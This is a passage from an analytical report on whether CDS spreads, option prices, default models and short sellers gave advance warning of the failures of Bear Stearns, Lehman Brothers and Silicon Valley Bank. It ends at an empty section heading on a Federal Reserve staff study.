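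Before markets opened on Friday, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent Bear $12.9 billion through JPMorgan against $13.8 billion of collateral (terms from the New Bagehot Project's *Ad-Hoc Emergency Liquidity*). The shares ended the day 79% lower than a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wall Street giant gets Fed bailout*. Their annualised volatility that day, measured from two-minute price changes, was 634%, but it had almost always been below 100% before the crisis. That evening officials told Bear that the loan would not be available after the weekend. JPMorgan agreed on Sunday to buy the firm for $2 a share and raised the price to $10 on 24 March.

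### How much warning the signals gave

Lead times are counted back from Bear's sale on Sunday 16 March. In the slow phase, Bear had the highest spread of the 45 firms about eight months before the sale. That was enough time to act, but having the highest spread is a weak signal because some bank always has it. Bear's spread was also more than four times the median, which was better evidence. A threshold of 300 basis points would have given much less time. Bear's spread crossed it, since its highest weekly average was 574 basis points, but probably only in the last few weeks. Sedacca's public warning came 11 days before the sale.

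In the final week, the option-implied probability reached 3% five days before the sale and 5% three days before it. The emergency loan came one day after the 5% reading. The share price fell on Monday, two days before the big repo lenders gave notice. A creditor who waited for these signals would have been leaving at the same time as other creditors.

### A bankruptcy probability from option prices

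A put option gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price, the strike, on a later date. A one-month put with a $10 strike on a $60 share is worth almost nothing unless the share price might collapse. Prices of puts and calls at many strikes therefore show how likely traders think each future share price is, after allowing for their attitude to risk.

Taylor and colleagues assume that the share price at expiry comes from one of three states. In the first two the firm survives, and the share price follows a lognormal distribution, the one behind the standard option formula. These states have probabilities p1 and p2, average prices F1 and F2, and volatilities σ1 and σ2. In the third state the firm is bankrupt and its shares are worth nothing. Its probability is q = 1 − p1 − p2. The price of a put with strike X and T years to expiry is then

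put price = q × X × exp(−rT) + p1 × put(F1, σ1) + p2 × put(F2, σ2)

where r is the risk-free interest rate and put(F, σ) is the standard formula's price for a given average and volatility. The formula for calls has no bankruptcy term, because a call on a worthless share pays nothing. The average price across the three states must equal the share's forward price, which is today's price adjusted for interest and dividends. A computer finds the values that best match the day's option prices, about 19 of them for Bear on a typical day.

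A 5% probability of bankruptcy adds about 50 cents to the price of a put with a $10 strike and about $1 to one with a $20 strike. The added value is proportional to the strike, which helps the model distinguish a worthless share from one with a low price. Adding the bankruptcy state cut the median squared pricing error for Bear by two-thirds.

The distinction between bankruptcy and a severe loss is still not sharp. For 11 March, a version of the model without bankruptcy fitted the same prices by giving one state an average share price below $10. The full model gave a 3% probability of bankruptcy and two states in which the bank survived, with average share prices of $47 and $70. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other ways to model extreme losses. Their figure is best read as the risk-neutral probability that shareholders lose nearly everything.

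They also calculated default probabilities from one-year CDS spreads, assuming a 50% recovery rate. The table shows averages for the month up to 17 March 2008 for Bear and JPMorgan, and up to 15 September 2008 for the other firms.

| | Options, until expiry (about two months) | CDS, one year |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Bank of America | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Merrill Lynch | 2.3% | 8.8% |
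| Bear Stearns | 3.1% | 10.5% |
| AIG | 3.8% | 12.5% |
| Lehman Brothers | 7.7% | 14.1% |

The six firms rank in the same order in both markets, and both acquirers look much safer than the rivals they bought. Neither market consistently moved first. Bear's CDS figure corresponds to a one-year spread of about 560 basis points, compared with about 80 for JPMorgan.

Bear's option average overstates the warning because it includes the 27% reading from the day after the sale was announced. Without that day, the average is about 1.9%, which is still roughly three times JPMorgan's.

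Bear also stood out only briefly. The default probabilities for Lehman and Merrill had been below 1% before the crisis at Bear, but both reached 9% on Monday 17 March. A 5% threshold would have flagged Bear on the previous Thursday and Lehman and Merrill by that Monday, although both stayed independent for another six months.

### One sick bank or a sick system

Eichengreen and colleagues measured how closely bank spreads moved together. They applied principal components analysis to the weekly changes in their 45 firms' spreads, which finds the single common movement that explains the most variation across all the series. Before July 2007 this movement explained just over 40% of the variation. By early March 2008 it explained 56%, and by May almost 60%.

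Before the crisis, the common movement was closely associated with the yields on risky company bonds, a measure of the economic outlook. From July 2007 that link weakened, and the link with the extra interest that banks charged for lending to one another grew stronger. Eichengreen and colleagues suggest that investors knew too little about which banks held the bad mortgages and so treated all banks as riskier. Molinaro similarly told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) that hedge funds were leaving every investment bank for the safety of commercial banks.

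By early March, more than half of the variation in a typical bank's spread came from factors that affected banks in general. The study also removed these common movements and tested whether one bank's spread was still related to another's. It found a statistically significant link in about 2.5% of 2,025 tests, less than the 5% expected by chance.

Individual spreads could still be informative. The calculation first puts every bank's series on the same scale, so it measures whether spreads rise in the same weeks and ignores how far they rise. Bear's spread could move in step with the others and still climb much further. The gap between a bank's spread and its peers' spreads is therefore a better guide to the bank's own condition than the direction of its spread.

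### Whether the signal was right

Bear's shares had traded at about $140 in March 2007, so even at $10 an investor who had held on since then lost about 93%. Creditors were protected because JPMorgan took over Bear's debts. Bear never defaulted, so there was no credit event and the sellers of protection owed nothing. Anyone who bought protection at high premiums in early March would have had to sell the contract before the rescue to make much of a profit.

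Bear Stearns did not default, so the alarm was false for CDS holders who needed a payout. But it came close. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) records that Bear expected to file for bankruptcy on 17 March if no buyer appeared. The fact that one firm did not default also does not refute a one-year default probability of 10.5%.

If investors had put the chance of a rescue at 50%, the 10.5% would imply about a 20% probability of failure. The signal correctly warned of failure. The option-based measure was also nearly right for shareholders, since $2 a share was close to zero. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that some investors saw the rescue as a precedent. This changed what later spreads meant.

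### Whether Bear was insolvent

Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, testified that until its sale Bear had more capital than the rules required. His colleague Erik Sirri testified that supervisors had not expected a run on a well-capitalised firm with high-quality assets (quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *SEC What Wasn't Working and Why*, 2009). Bear's chief executive, Alan Schwartz, also insisted that the firm was short of cash rather than capital. The best evidence for this view is that some lenders refused even government bonds as collateral. Fear of being caught up in a bankruptcy can explain that refusal, but doubts about mortgages cannot explain it directly.

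Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson disagreed and told the inquiry that Bear had a capital problem as well. JPMorgan would not buy the firm until the Federal Reserve agreed to help finance a large block of Bear's mortgage assets. JPMorgan would bear the first losses on them and the Fed any further losses. This shows that JPMorgan doubted the value of the assets, though a buyer with one weekend to inspect them would want protection even if they were sound. The price of $2 a share is poor evidence of what Bear was worth. According to its board minutes, JPMorgan had considered paying more, but the government objected to giving Bear's shareholders a better deal.

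Bear's capital figures do not establish whether it was solvent before the run either. The SEC's Inspector General found that Bear met the capital and liquidity requirements, but did not check the amounts independently. Bear held more hard-to-value mortgage assets than equity, so it could already have been insolvent if it had overvalued them by enough. It may also have been solvent at the values in its books but insolvent at the prices a forced sale would have brought. Paulson expected that in a bankruptcy Bear's counterparties would seize their collateral and try to sell it all at once, driving prices down further. A CDS spread cannot distinguish insolvency before the run from insolvency caused by a forced sale, because either could have ended in default.

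## Lehman Brothers, September 2008

Lehman Brothers was the fourth-largest American investment bank and, like Bear Stearns, borrowed heavily through repos. It filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, six months after Bear's sale, with reported assets of $639 billion. The filing was a credit event that required sellers of CDS protection to pay, so Lehman is a more direct test of the CDS spread than Bear, whose debts JPMorgan took over.

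### The spread and the share price from March to September

Lehman's share price fell well before the firm reported a loss. *Liquidity, leverage, and Lehman* (Chen, Chidambaran and colleagues, 2014) puts the market value of its shares at $35.1 billion at the end of January, $26.8 billion a month later and about $20.8 billion at the end of March. Over the same period Lehman announced a first-quarter profit of $489 million.

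Lehman's CDS spread peaked in March, according to Fernández of IESE Business School. Spreads on Wall Street banks then fell because the Federal Reserve had begun to offer them emergency loans, and in early April Lehman raised $4 billion by selling preferred stock. By early May its five-year spread was down to about 188 basis points.

In June Lehman announced a second-quarter loss of $2.8 billion. GlobalCapital's *Credit Through the Looking-Glass*, which gave the loss as $2.9 billion, noted that the swap market reacted calmly. The spread was 220 basis points, 80 below the previous week's high, while the shares were weak. One possible explanation is that Lehman also raised $6 billion of new capital that month. New capital protects creditors at once but dilutes existing shareholders, so the swap spread and the share price could diverge without either being wrong.

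The table converts the spreads into default probabilities with the shortcut formula, a constant hazard rate and the usual 40% recovery.

| 2008 | Five-year spread (basis points) | Default within one year | Default within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early May | 188 | 3.1% | 14.5% |
| June, the week before the loss | 300 | 4.9% | 22.1% |
| June, after the loss | 220 | 3.6% | 16.8% |
| 20 August | 376 | 6.1% | 26.9% |

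The August figure comes from CFO magazine, which called Lehman the next test of whether the swap market could judge a bank. Lehman failed 26 days later. Assuming a constant hazard rate, the spread implied about a 1 in 220 chance of default within those 26 days.

CFO also reported the argument that such spreads should not be taken seriously, because many contracts traded thinly and speculation added noise. It cited Iceland as an example of a panic that had passed. Spreads on the Icelandic banks Kaupthing and Glitnir rose in July to 35% above Bear Stearns's level before its sale and eased after the banks published their results, but both banks collapsed that October.

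Fernández does not consider Lehman's spread particularly high, even at the time of the bankruptcy. That judgement is fair if Lehman is compared with Bear, whose five-year spread reached 740 basis points, but less so if it is compared with its peers at the time. Of the six firms that Taylor, Tzeng and Widdicks compared, Lehman had the highest average for one-year swaps. That average corresponds to a spread of about 760 basis points in the month to 15 September, though it may include the day of the filing.

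Lehman's shares traded at around $38 at the end of March. On Wednesday 10 September, the firm announced that it expected to lose another $3.9 billion in the third quarter, and on Friday the shares closed at $3.65.

If the warning threshold is 300 basis points, Lehman's spread crossed it about six months before the bank failed. If the spread peaked in March, it must have been above 376 basis points then. But it fell back well below 300 by May. A supervisor who relaxed at that point would not have had a second warning until June, and that warning lasted only about a week.

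### Moody's estimate

Lehman's one-year EDF was 0.1% six months before the bankruptcy and 0.6% three months before, according to a December 2010 research note by Munves and others for Moody's. *Finding the Bad Apples in the Barrel* (Kerry, 2019) cites these figures, and *Discussion of "The End of Market Discipline"* (Atkeson, 2013) reproduces the page.

On the Monday after Bear Stearns's sale, six months before Lehman's bankruptcy, Lehman's share options implied a 9% chance of bankruptcy within a couple of months, 90 times the one-year EDF. The option figure includes a risk premium, but that is very unlikely to explain a gap this large. The EDF also uses share volatility from a longer, calmer period, and it converts distance to default into a probability using a table that contains few failures of large financial firms.

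Moody's replied that users should compare a firm's EDF with those of its peers. By that comparison, Lehman's EDF was a warning, because it had worsened much more than those of financial institutions worldwide. Kerry summarises the reply more cautiously, saying only that Lehman's EDF was higher than those of some other banks. The reply supports using the EDF to rank banks, but anyone who read 0.6% as a probability of default would have seen little cause for concern.

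The note gives two further reasons for the low figure, both concerning what Lehman told the public. The first is an accounting device called Repo 105. Lehman borrowed against securities overnight but recorded the loans as sales, which removed both the securities and the debt from its quarter-end balance sheet. Moody's put the concealed amount at about $60 billion. The EDF would have been higher with those debts included.

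Lehman reported a reserve of $35–40 billion in cash and easily sold assets, which it described as free of any claim. But it pledged these assets to its banks during the day and released them each afternoon, so they counted as free overnight. A few days before the bankruptcy, the banks asked to keep the pledges overnight, and the reserve disappeared.

The loss of the reserve is relevant to Atkeson's argument that a firm defaults when it is insolvent and its creditors are also demanding cash. Merton's model captures the risk of insolvency, but it fixes the repayment date in advance and so ignores the risk that creditors will demand their money early. Atkeson suggests that short-dated CDS spreads might measure this second risk. During the crisis, six-month spreads on Citigroup and Bank of America rose above their five-year spreads, but so did those on Walmart, Exxon Mobil and Procter & Gamble.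 An inverted curve was therefore poor evidence that any particular bank was in trouble.

### A model built from Lehman's debt schedule

Chen and colleagues replaced the single repayment date with Lehman's actual schedule. They collected data on every bond the firm had sold to the public. In January 2008 these bonds totaled $170.3 billion, with $19.2 billion due in 2008 and $22.1 billion in 2009. They left out most of the repos and other short-term debts, reasoning that Lehman could repay them by selling liquid assets of about the same value. The remaining, less liquid assets had to support the bonds.

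The calculation runs as follows.

- A branching tree sets out the possible future values of these assets, with eight steps a year for 30 years.
- At each date when debt falls due, the shareholders compare the payment with what their shares would be worth if they made it. If the shares would be worth less, nobody would put in new capital, and the firm defaults.
- Working backwards from the last date gives a value and a volatility for the shares today. A computer adjusts the value and volatility of the assets until both results match the market.
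- The share of paths through the tree that have hit a default by a given year is the probability of default by then.

The result depends on whether the firm pays debts that fall due by raising new share capital, which shrinks its debt, or by borrowing again. The paper illustrates this with a small firm that has assets of 300, an asset volatility of 10% and three debts.

| Debts due after one, two and three years | How the firm pays | Value of shares | Default in the first year |
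|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 275 | New share capital | 27.4 | 16.9% |
| 10, 20, 275 | New debt | 8 | 65.3% |
| 275, 10, 20 | New debt | 0 | 100% |

The rows with new debt overstate the risk. The value of 8 follows only if the shareholders pay 10 in the first year, 30 in the second and 305 in the third, which means they pay the first debt three times. In a real refinancing, new lenders would supply the money for the earlier payments.

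For Lehman, Chen and colleagues assumed a half-and-half policy. Their formula carries half of each payment forward even though the shareholders have already paid it in full, so the probabilities for Lehman are probably too high as well. The model's asset value below which Lehman would default a year later also suggests this. It is more than $430 billion in June and more than $780 billion in September, although the public bonds never reached $180 billion.

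The table gives the main results. A forward probability is the chance that a firm defaults during a later period, given that it survives until that period begins. Chen and colleagues treat it as their early warning signal.

| End of month, 2008 | Default within one year | One-year forward probability | Two-year forward probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 33% | below 5% | below 5% |
| March | 73% | 21% | 36% |
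| April | 52% | 30% | 40% |
| May | not given | below 9% | below 9% |
| June | 83% | 22% | 30% |
| August | just under 70% | 68% | 85% |

If a forward probability of 20% is the threshold, the first warning came at the end of March, five and a half months before the bankruptcy. It ended at the end of May, just before Lehman announced its first big loss, and returned a month later.

The paper also estimates how much capital would have made Lehman safe in March, assuming that it would repay its debts with new share capital from then on. Raising $5 billion would have left the default probability above 10%, and getting it below 5% would have taken $15 billion. Lehman raised $4 billion. Under the same assumption, the March default probability is only a little over 10% even without a rescue, compared with 82% if Lehman refinanced all its debts. An outsider in March 2008 could not have known which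 assumption to use, and the choice affects the estimate more than anything in the market data does.

#### What came from hindsight

The share prices, the volatility and the list of public bonds were available at the time, but other parts of the model were not. Chen and colleagues finished their first version in 2009 and later added private debts and collateral positions from documents that the official inquiry and Lehman's bankruptcy examiner had released. They also added the month-end Repo 105 amounts to the debts due within a year. They chose the half-and-half policy after the failure too, partly because it produced reasonable-looking results.

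The sharp rise in Lehman's default probability in March came from its share price and above all from the price's volatility, which jumped when Bear Stearns collapsed. The hidden debts do not explain the rise, since Repo 105 borrowing fell from $49.1 billion at the end of February to $24.6 billion at the end of March. Other investment banks' shares also became volatile that month, but the paper applies its model only to Lehman. Merrill Lynch or Goldman Sachs might have scored 70% as well.

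#### Comparison with the standard model

A second version of the model sorts Lehman's debts by rank in bankruptcy. It gives a one-year default probability of 3.1% at the end of February, 41.5% at the end of May and 50.4% at the end of August. Chen and colleagues note that the Merton and KMV formulas would give probabilities of the same order of magnitude.

Two weeks after the 41.5% reading, Moody's EDF for Lehman was 0.6%. Both figures come from Merton-type models, so Merton's basic idea cannot explain the low EDF. The likelier causes are the different volatility estimate, the hidden debts and Moody's conversion table. It is also hard to credit the debt schedule with an earlier warning. Including it gave higher readings at the start of the year, but by the end of May the resulting forward probabilities had dropped below 9%, while the simpler approach gave a figure above 40%.

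### How the rescue of Bear Stearns could hold the spread down

After the Federal Reserve helped save Bear Stearns's creditors, investors had reason to expect the same for Lehman's. In *Bank Rescues and Bailout Expectations*, Hett and Schmidt (2013) looked for evidence of this change in expectations in market prices. Their test relies on the fact that a rescue protects creditors but does little for shareholders.

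When a firm loses value, both its shares and its debt fall. The hedge ratio is the change in the value of the debt divided by the change in the value of the shares, for the same small change in the value of the firm. It is close to zero for a sound firm, because shareholders absorb nearly the whole loss, and it rises as the firm weakens. If creditors expect a rescue with probability P, they bear only part of the loss, and

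hedge ratio with possible rescue = hedge ratio without rescue × (1 − P).

If investors think a rescue is more likely, the hedge ratio should respond less to signs of risk at the bank. Hett and Schmidt used CDS spreads and share prices from before the crisis to estimate the normal response, then checked whether it changed. After March 2008, the response weakened for investment banks and other large financial institutions but not for companies outside finance, which counts against the idea that the crisis had simply disturbed all prices.

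Expectations of a rescue can have a large effect on a CDS spread. Suppose that a bank's hazard rate of insolvency is 4% a year, that investors put the chance of no rescue at 80%, and that recovery is 40%. The spread is 0.04 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 192 basis points. If the hazard rate then doubles to 8% while the chance of no rescue halves to 40%, the spread is still 192 basis points, but the bank's shares would fall.

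Lehman's spread and share price diverged similarly in June. The new capital raised that month could also have caused this, as could the Federal Reserve's lending facility, which made investment banks less likely to run out of cash. Hett and Schmidt studied large institutions as a group, so their result makes a hidden weakening at Lehman plausible but does not measure it.

Market reactions after the bankruptcy support the view that many investors had counted on a rescue. Officials justified letting Lehman fail partly by arguing that markets had had time to prepare, which they had not had with Bear Stearns. Dumontaux and Pop (2013), in *Contagion Effects in the Aftermath of Lehman's Collapse*, found abnormal jumps in the CDS spreads of the surviving firms and the worst share price losses at the largest ones. Prices would have moved much less if investors had fully prepared. The losses were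 also larger at firms in poorer condition, so investors did distinguish between stronger and weaker firms.

Investors still expected rescues after Lehman failed. Within days the government saved the insurer AIG, and a general bank rescue programme followed. Hett and Schmidt find that the link between risk and prices weakened further, this time across the whole financial sector. The decline in bailout expectations that Berndt, Duffie and Zhu measured must therefore have come after the emergency.

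### Trading in the last days

Gehrig and Haas (2014), in *Anomalous Trading Prior to Lehman Brothers' Failure*, examined trades in Lehman's shares in September. The number of shares traded and the size of individual trades rose significantly on Monday 8 September, two days before Lehman announced its third-quarter loss. Some traders may have known or guessed what was coming.

When share dealers suspect that a customer knows more than they do, they usually protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. Gehrig and Haas found no sign of increased concern among dealers until the loss was public. Individual trades barely moved the price, which absorbed new information within about half a second on average. The market worked smoothly until the bankruptcy was announced.

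The rise in volume gave one week's warning, but it would have been hard to interpret at the time because volume also rises when a firm is merely in the news. Trading was smooth, but even in an efficient market, prices can adjust to each announcement in half a second and still reflect false accounts if those are all that most traders have.

### The auction and the August probabilities

Swap holders settled their contracts through an auction of Lehman's bonds on 10 October 2008. The auction priced the senior bonds at 8.625% of face value, so sellers of protection paid 91.375% of the amount insured. Someone who had insured $10 million of debt at 376 basis points on 20 August would have owed about $27,000 in premiums by the day of the bankruptcy and received about $9.1 million.

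With a recovery rate of 8.625% instead of 40%, the August spread implies a hazard rate of 0.0376 / 0.91375, or about 4.1% a year. The table also shows the chance of insolvency if investors saw a 50% chance of a rescue.

| Assumptions for 20 August | Within one year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Default, 40% recovery | 6.1% | 26.9% |
| Default, 8.625% recovery | 4.0% | 18.6% |
| Insolvency, 40% recovery and an even chance of rescue | 11.8% | 46.6% |
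| Insolvency, 8.625% recovery and an even chance of rescue | 7.9% | 33.7% |

The warning looks weaker when calculated with the true recovery, but sellers probably expected a recovery near the usual 40% and did not foresee such a low one. If they had known the true recovery and judged default equally likely, they would have charged about 573 basis points.

The debt-schedule model did no better at estimating recovery. For the end of August, it put recovery at 100% on Lehman's senior long-term debt and 41% on its junior debt. Those figures assume that Lehman could sell all its assets at once at their estimated market value, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge was close to impossible for some of the assets.

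### Whether Lehman was insolvent

Lehman's last full set of published accounts, for 31 May, showed assets of $639.4 billion and debts of $613.2 billion. On those figures it was solvent, with $26.3 billion left for shareholders. About $93 billion of the assets were mortgages, mortgage securities and real estate held for sale. If these were worth 28% less than stated, and everything else was correct, nothing was left for shareholders.

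Chen and colleagues argue that Lehman's condition caused the run. Lenders stopped renewing the firm's repos because they had looked at its leverage and the quality of its assets. No potential buyer that weekend would take on Lehman's debts without public money, which supports this view. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, has maintained that Lehman lacked the collateral for a loan large enough to save it.

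The opposing view is that Lehman was short of cash and that the authorities could have lent it what it needed. After years studying the bankruptcy records, the economist Laurence Ball concluded that Lehman had enough collateral for such a loan and was near the border of solvency, and may have been solvent. Dumontaux and Pop attribute the lack of a buyer to the government's refusal to offer the kind of financing JPMorgan had received to buy Bear Stearns. Hett and Schmidt treat funding trouble as a separate risk that can bring down a fairly sound bank.

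Lehman's use of Repo 105 shows that it misled investors about its leverage, but it is weaker evidence of insolvency than it seems, because the transactions hid assets and debts in equal amounts. Adding back the $50.4 billion that Lehman moved off its books at the end of May raises its assets from about 24 times shareholders' equity to about 26 times, but leaves the equity unchanged.

The auction price put the recovery on Lehman's senior bonds at 8.625%. Applied to the May accounts, that means a loss of about $101 billion on those bonds, after the entire $17.6 billion of junior debt and $26.3 billion of equity had been lost. The total is about $145 billion, or 23% of all assets. More than half of the assets were of kinds that normally sell easily, such as government bonds and listed shares, so the accounts can hardly have been wrong by that much in May. Much of the loss must have come later,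 from the bankruptcy and from the panic in which the auction took place. A loss a fifth as large would still have wiped out the shareholders, but the auction price cannot show whether Lehman had lost that much by 14 September.

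## Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was the sixteenth-largest bank in the United States, with $209 billion in assets, when it failed on 10 March 2023. Its losses were on government-backed bonds with known market prices, whereas outsiders could not check what Lehman's mortgage assets were worth. SVB's listed parent, SVB Financial Group, published the losses every quarter, and by November 2022 readers of its balance sheet could see that they were as large as the group's equity. The case therefore shows how share prices behave when the evidence of insolvency is public.

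### From boom to run

SVB served start-ups and the funds that invest in them. *Contagion Effects of the Silicon Valley Bank Run* (Choi, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Yorulmazer, 2023) reports that SVB's deposits rose from $102 billion to $189 billion in 2021, as clients raised money in a technology boom. SVB put much of this money into mortgage bonds with very long maturities. In 2022 interest rates rose, the bonds lost value, and start-ups began to spend their deposits faster than they could raise new money. About 94% of the deposits were uninsured.

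The main dates come mostly from the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 November 2021 | Share price peaks |
| March 2022 | Federal Reserve starts to raise interest rates |
| April 2022 | Bets against the shares start to grow |
| 30 September 2022 | Unrealised losses on bonds held to maturity exceed equity |
| 18 January 2023 | A short seller sets out the losses on Twitter |
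| 22 February 2023 | Financial Times reports that short sellers are targeting SVB |
| 8 March, evening | SVB reveals a $1.8 billion loss on selling $21 billion of bonds, and plans to raise $2.25 billion of capital |
| 9 March | Depositors withdraw $42 billion; shares fall more than 60% |
| 10 March | SVB expects withdrawals of over $100 billion more; California's regulator closes it |

On 12 March the government guaranteed all of SVB's deposits, but Signature Bank failed the same day. Within the week, the panic had spread to Credit Suisse in Switzerland.

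### The losses and the capital ratio

A bank can record bonds, like loans, at roughly what it paid if it intends to keep them until they mature. It must disclose the market value of these "held-to-maturity" bonds, but a fall in that value does not reduce its reported equity. The table compares the recorded and market values in billions of dollars. The first two columns come from SVB Financial Group's *Form 10-Q* (2022) and the last from *Chart of the week Silicon Valley Bank* by ICAEW, the English accountants' institute.

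| | 31 Dec 2021 | 30 Sept 2022 | 31 Dec 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-to-maturity bonds in the accounts | 98.2 | 93.3 | 91 |
| The same bonds at market value | 97.2 | 77.4 | 76 |
| Unrealised loss | 1.0 | 15.9 | 15 |
| Shareholders' equity | 16.2 | 15.5 | 16 |
| Loss as a share of equity | 6% | 103% | over 90% |

The loss grew through the first three quarters of 2022. *Failure of SVB Oversight* (Rosengren and Comati, 2026) shows that the bonds' market value fell almost in step with each rise in interest rates. At the end of the year the bonds had an average duration of 6.2 years, so a rise of one percentage point in yields would cut their value by about 6%, or $5.7 billion. A rise of a little under three points would account for the whole loss.

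None of this affected the capital ratio that supervisors and analysts watched most closely. SVB's common equity tier 1 ratio, which divides shareholders' capital by risk-weighted assets, was 12% at the end of 2022, compared with an average of 10% at other large banks. The capital figure left out losses on held-to-maturity bonds, and a bank of SVB's class could also leave out losses on "available-for-sale" bonds, although these reduce equity in the accounts. The risk weights reflected the chance that a borrower would not repay, which is tiny for government-backed mortgage bonds, but did not account for the danger from rising rates.

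Accounting rules also made it hard for the bank to sell its held-to-maturity bonds. If it sold some of them, it would generally have to revalue all of them at market prices and record $15 billion of losses at once.

### How insolvent the bank was

The $15.9 billion loss slightly exceeded SVB's $15.5 billion of equity, which suggests that the bank was barely insolvent at the end of September, though two adjustments make this less clear.

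- **Tax.** Losses reduce future tax bills. SVB recorded tax relief of about 28% on its available-for-sale losses, and the same rate would reduce the held-to-maturity loss to $11.4 billion. Without preferred stock, goodwill and other intangible assets, equity was $11.3 billion. Ordinary shareholders' stake would have been roughly zero, with $3.6 billion of preferred stock still protecting depositors. But tax relief is worth little to a bank that never earns another profit.
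- **Cheap deposits.** SVB paid no interest on $94 billion of its deposits. If market rates are 4%, that saves about $3.8 billion a year, so a little over four years of savings would cover the loss on the bonds.

The deposits were valuable to SVB only while depositors stayed, and these interest-free deposits had already shrunk by a quarter in nine months. SVB was like the small bank in the earlier example, whose shares still have a positive value because of its deposit business. It could survive if its customers kept their money there, but otherwise it was insolvent or close to it. SVB also carried its loans, many of them to start-ups, at cost.

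### What the share price showed

SVB's shares fell through 2022, and by 22 February 2023 they were worth half what they had been at the start of 2022, according to the Financial Times' *Silicon Valley Bank profit squeeze in tech downturn attracts short sellers* (2023). They were fairly stable in early 2023 until the announcement on 8 March.

Rosengren and Comati consider the long fall a warning that supervisors should have investigated. It may have been one, but the shares peaked when the loss on held-to-maturity bonds was still very small, so the early part of the fall could reflect that loss only if investors were anticipating it. SVB's shares also tended to move with technology shares. From 2010 to mid-2020, their correlation with a fund that tracks the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 index was 0.64, the second highest among 119 banks. After allowing for movements in bank shares generally,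 a 1% move in the fund went with a 0.25% move in SVB's shares before July 2020 and a 0.54% move afterwards. A fall in technology shares could therefore explain much of the decline in SVB's shares in 2022, even if investors had no concern about the bank's solvency.

Rosengren and Comati also present the doubling of this sensitivity as an early sign of trouble, and link it to a freeze in new share listings. But the doubling came before the bonds lost value, and the Federal Reserve describes 2021 as a year of exceptional fundraising by SVB's clients.

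They also calculated a Merton-type distance to default for SVB, and it gave little warning. They attribute this to its reliance on accounting values. That can be only part of the reason, because Merton's model takes only debts from the accounts, and SVB's debts were mostly deposits whose amount was not in doubt. As long as investors valued the shares highly and the share price was not too volatile, the model could not detect the insolvency.

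### Whether there was a usable CDS spread

SVB probably had no CDS spread worth following. The Federal Reserve's review of how outsiders saw the bank covers its share price, analysts' recommendations, short selling and credit ratings, but includes no CDS spread. Rosengren and Comati, who were looking for missed warnings, do not use one either. A dealer may still have quoted a price, but there was little debt to insure. The group's $3.4 billion of long-term debt was less than 2% of its liabilities, while deposits made up 90%, so even a well-traded swap would have covered only a small part of what SVB owed.

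Credit ratings were no substitute. Before March 2023, Moody's had last changed its rating of the group in 2007.

### The short sellers

A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and profits if they can be bought back at a lower price. Short interest is the number of shares sold this way and not yet bought back. SVB's short interest began to rise in April 2022, about when the bank began building up large unrealised losses. That was eleven months before the failure, but a rise without a stated threshold or a comparison with other banks is weak evidence. Bets against technology shares or bank profits would also raise short interest.

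William Martin, a former hedge fund manager, gave his reasons on Twitter on 18 January 2023, 51 days before the failure. He wrote that SVB had $15.9 billion of losses on held-to-maturity bonds and only $11.5 billion of tangible common equity (ordinary shareholders' equity minus intangible assets). He concluded that the bank "would be functionally underwater if it were liquidated today". Lee (2023), in *For nearly 2 months, a short seller was warning on Twitter*, reports that Martin had begun by looking for bad loans to start-ups and found the bond losses instead. Martin also knew that depositors were withdrawing money, but he told Lee that he had never expected the collapse to come so quickly.

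The research firm Bleecker Street also began to short SVB in January, but did not explain why until the day the bank closed. Its partner Dale Wettlaufer said SVB had a problem with profits as well as bond losses. Mathews (2023) reports in *A Silicon Valley Bank short seller explains how he knew* that SVB's interest bill on deposits had risen from $62 million in 2021 to $862 million in 2022, and that Wettlaufer expected it to reach almost $4 billion in 2023. The firm's founder, Chris Drose, said that "you never short something thinking it will go into receivership".

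Short sellers picked the right bank, and Martin also identified the right weakness, but they were betting that the share price would fall and did not forecast a failure. Most analysts did not share even that view. On 1 March, 12 recommended buying SVB's shares, 11 holding them and one selling.

According to American Banker's *Who saw it coming?*, short interest in the largest fund of regional bank shares peaked on 3 March, a week before SVB failed, at about 78% of the fund's shares, the highest level in at least a year. Short interest in a fund does not show which bank is in danger, and investors often short such funds to offset risks in other holdings.

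### Which weaknesses had investors priced?

Choi and colleagues compared 224 American banks to test whether the market had anticipated the trouble. They measured each bank's share return in excess of the S&P 500 index over two periods, the year to 31 January 2023 and the weeks from 1 February to 17 March, which include the failure. They used regressions to identify which balance-sheet features at the end of 2022 were associated with lower returns. If investors had already worried about a weakness, banks with more of it should have had lower returns in the first period.

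The table gives the difference in return, in percentage points, for a bank one standard deviation above average on each feature.

| Feature | Year before | Weeks around the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deposits that is uninsured | −4.2 | −3.4 |
| Held-to-maturity losses relative to capital | −0.7 (not significant) | −4.6 |
| Cash as a share of assets | +5.2 | +3.6 |

Investors had marked down banks that relied on uninsured deposits or held little cash, but they had not significantly marked down banks with large bond losses. In a second test, Choi and colleagues added each bank's earlier return to the regression for the weeks around the failure. The effect of bond losses barely changed, but the effect of uninsured deposits shrank from 3.4 to 2.5 points, which also suggests that investors had anticipated part of it.

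After the run, bond losses were associated with lower share returns mainly at banks that also had many uninsured deposits, whose withdrawal could force a sale of the bonds. Holding more bonds did not protect a bank's shares, even though regulators count government-backed bonds as highly liquid.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the finding on bond losses. First, the measure Choi and colleagues use hardly varies between banks. The average loss in their data is 0.21% of capital, with a standard deviation of 2.2%. SVB's loss was nearly as large as its capital, and one such bank would by itself raise the average to about 0.4%, so the data seem to understate SVB's loss. First Republic, with a loss of almost 30% of capital, must account for most of the variation, and the estimates for both periods depend heavily on that one bank. Second, when they ran the regression day by day, they found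 that banks with larger bond losses were already falling behind in early February 2023, whereas uninsured deposits made no significant difference until early March, which is the reverse of the pattern for 2022.

### The Federal Reserve staff study

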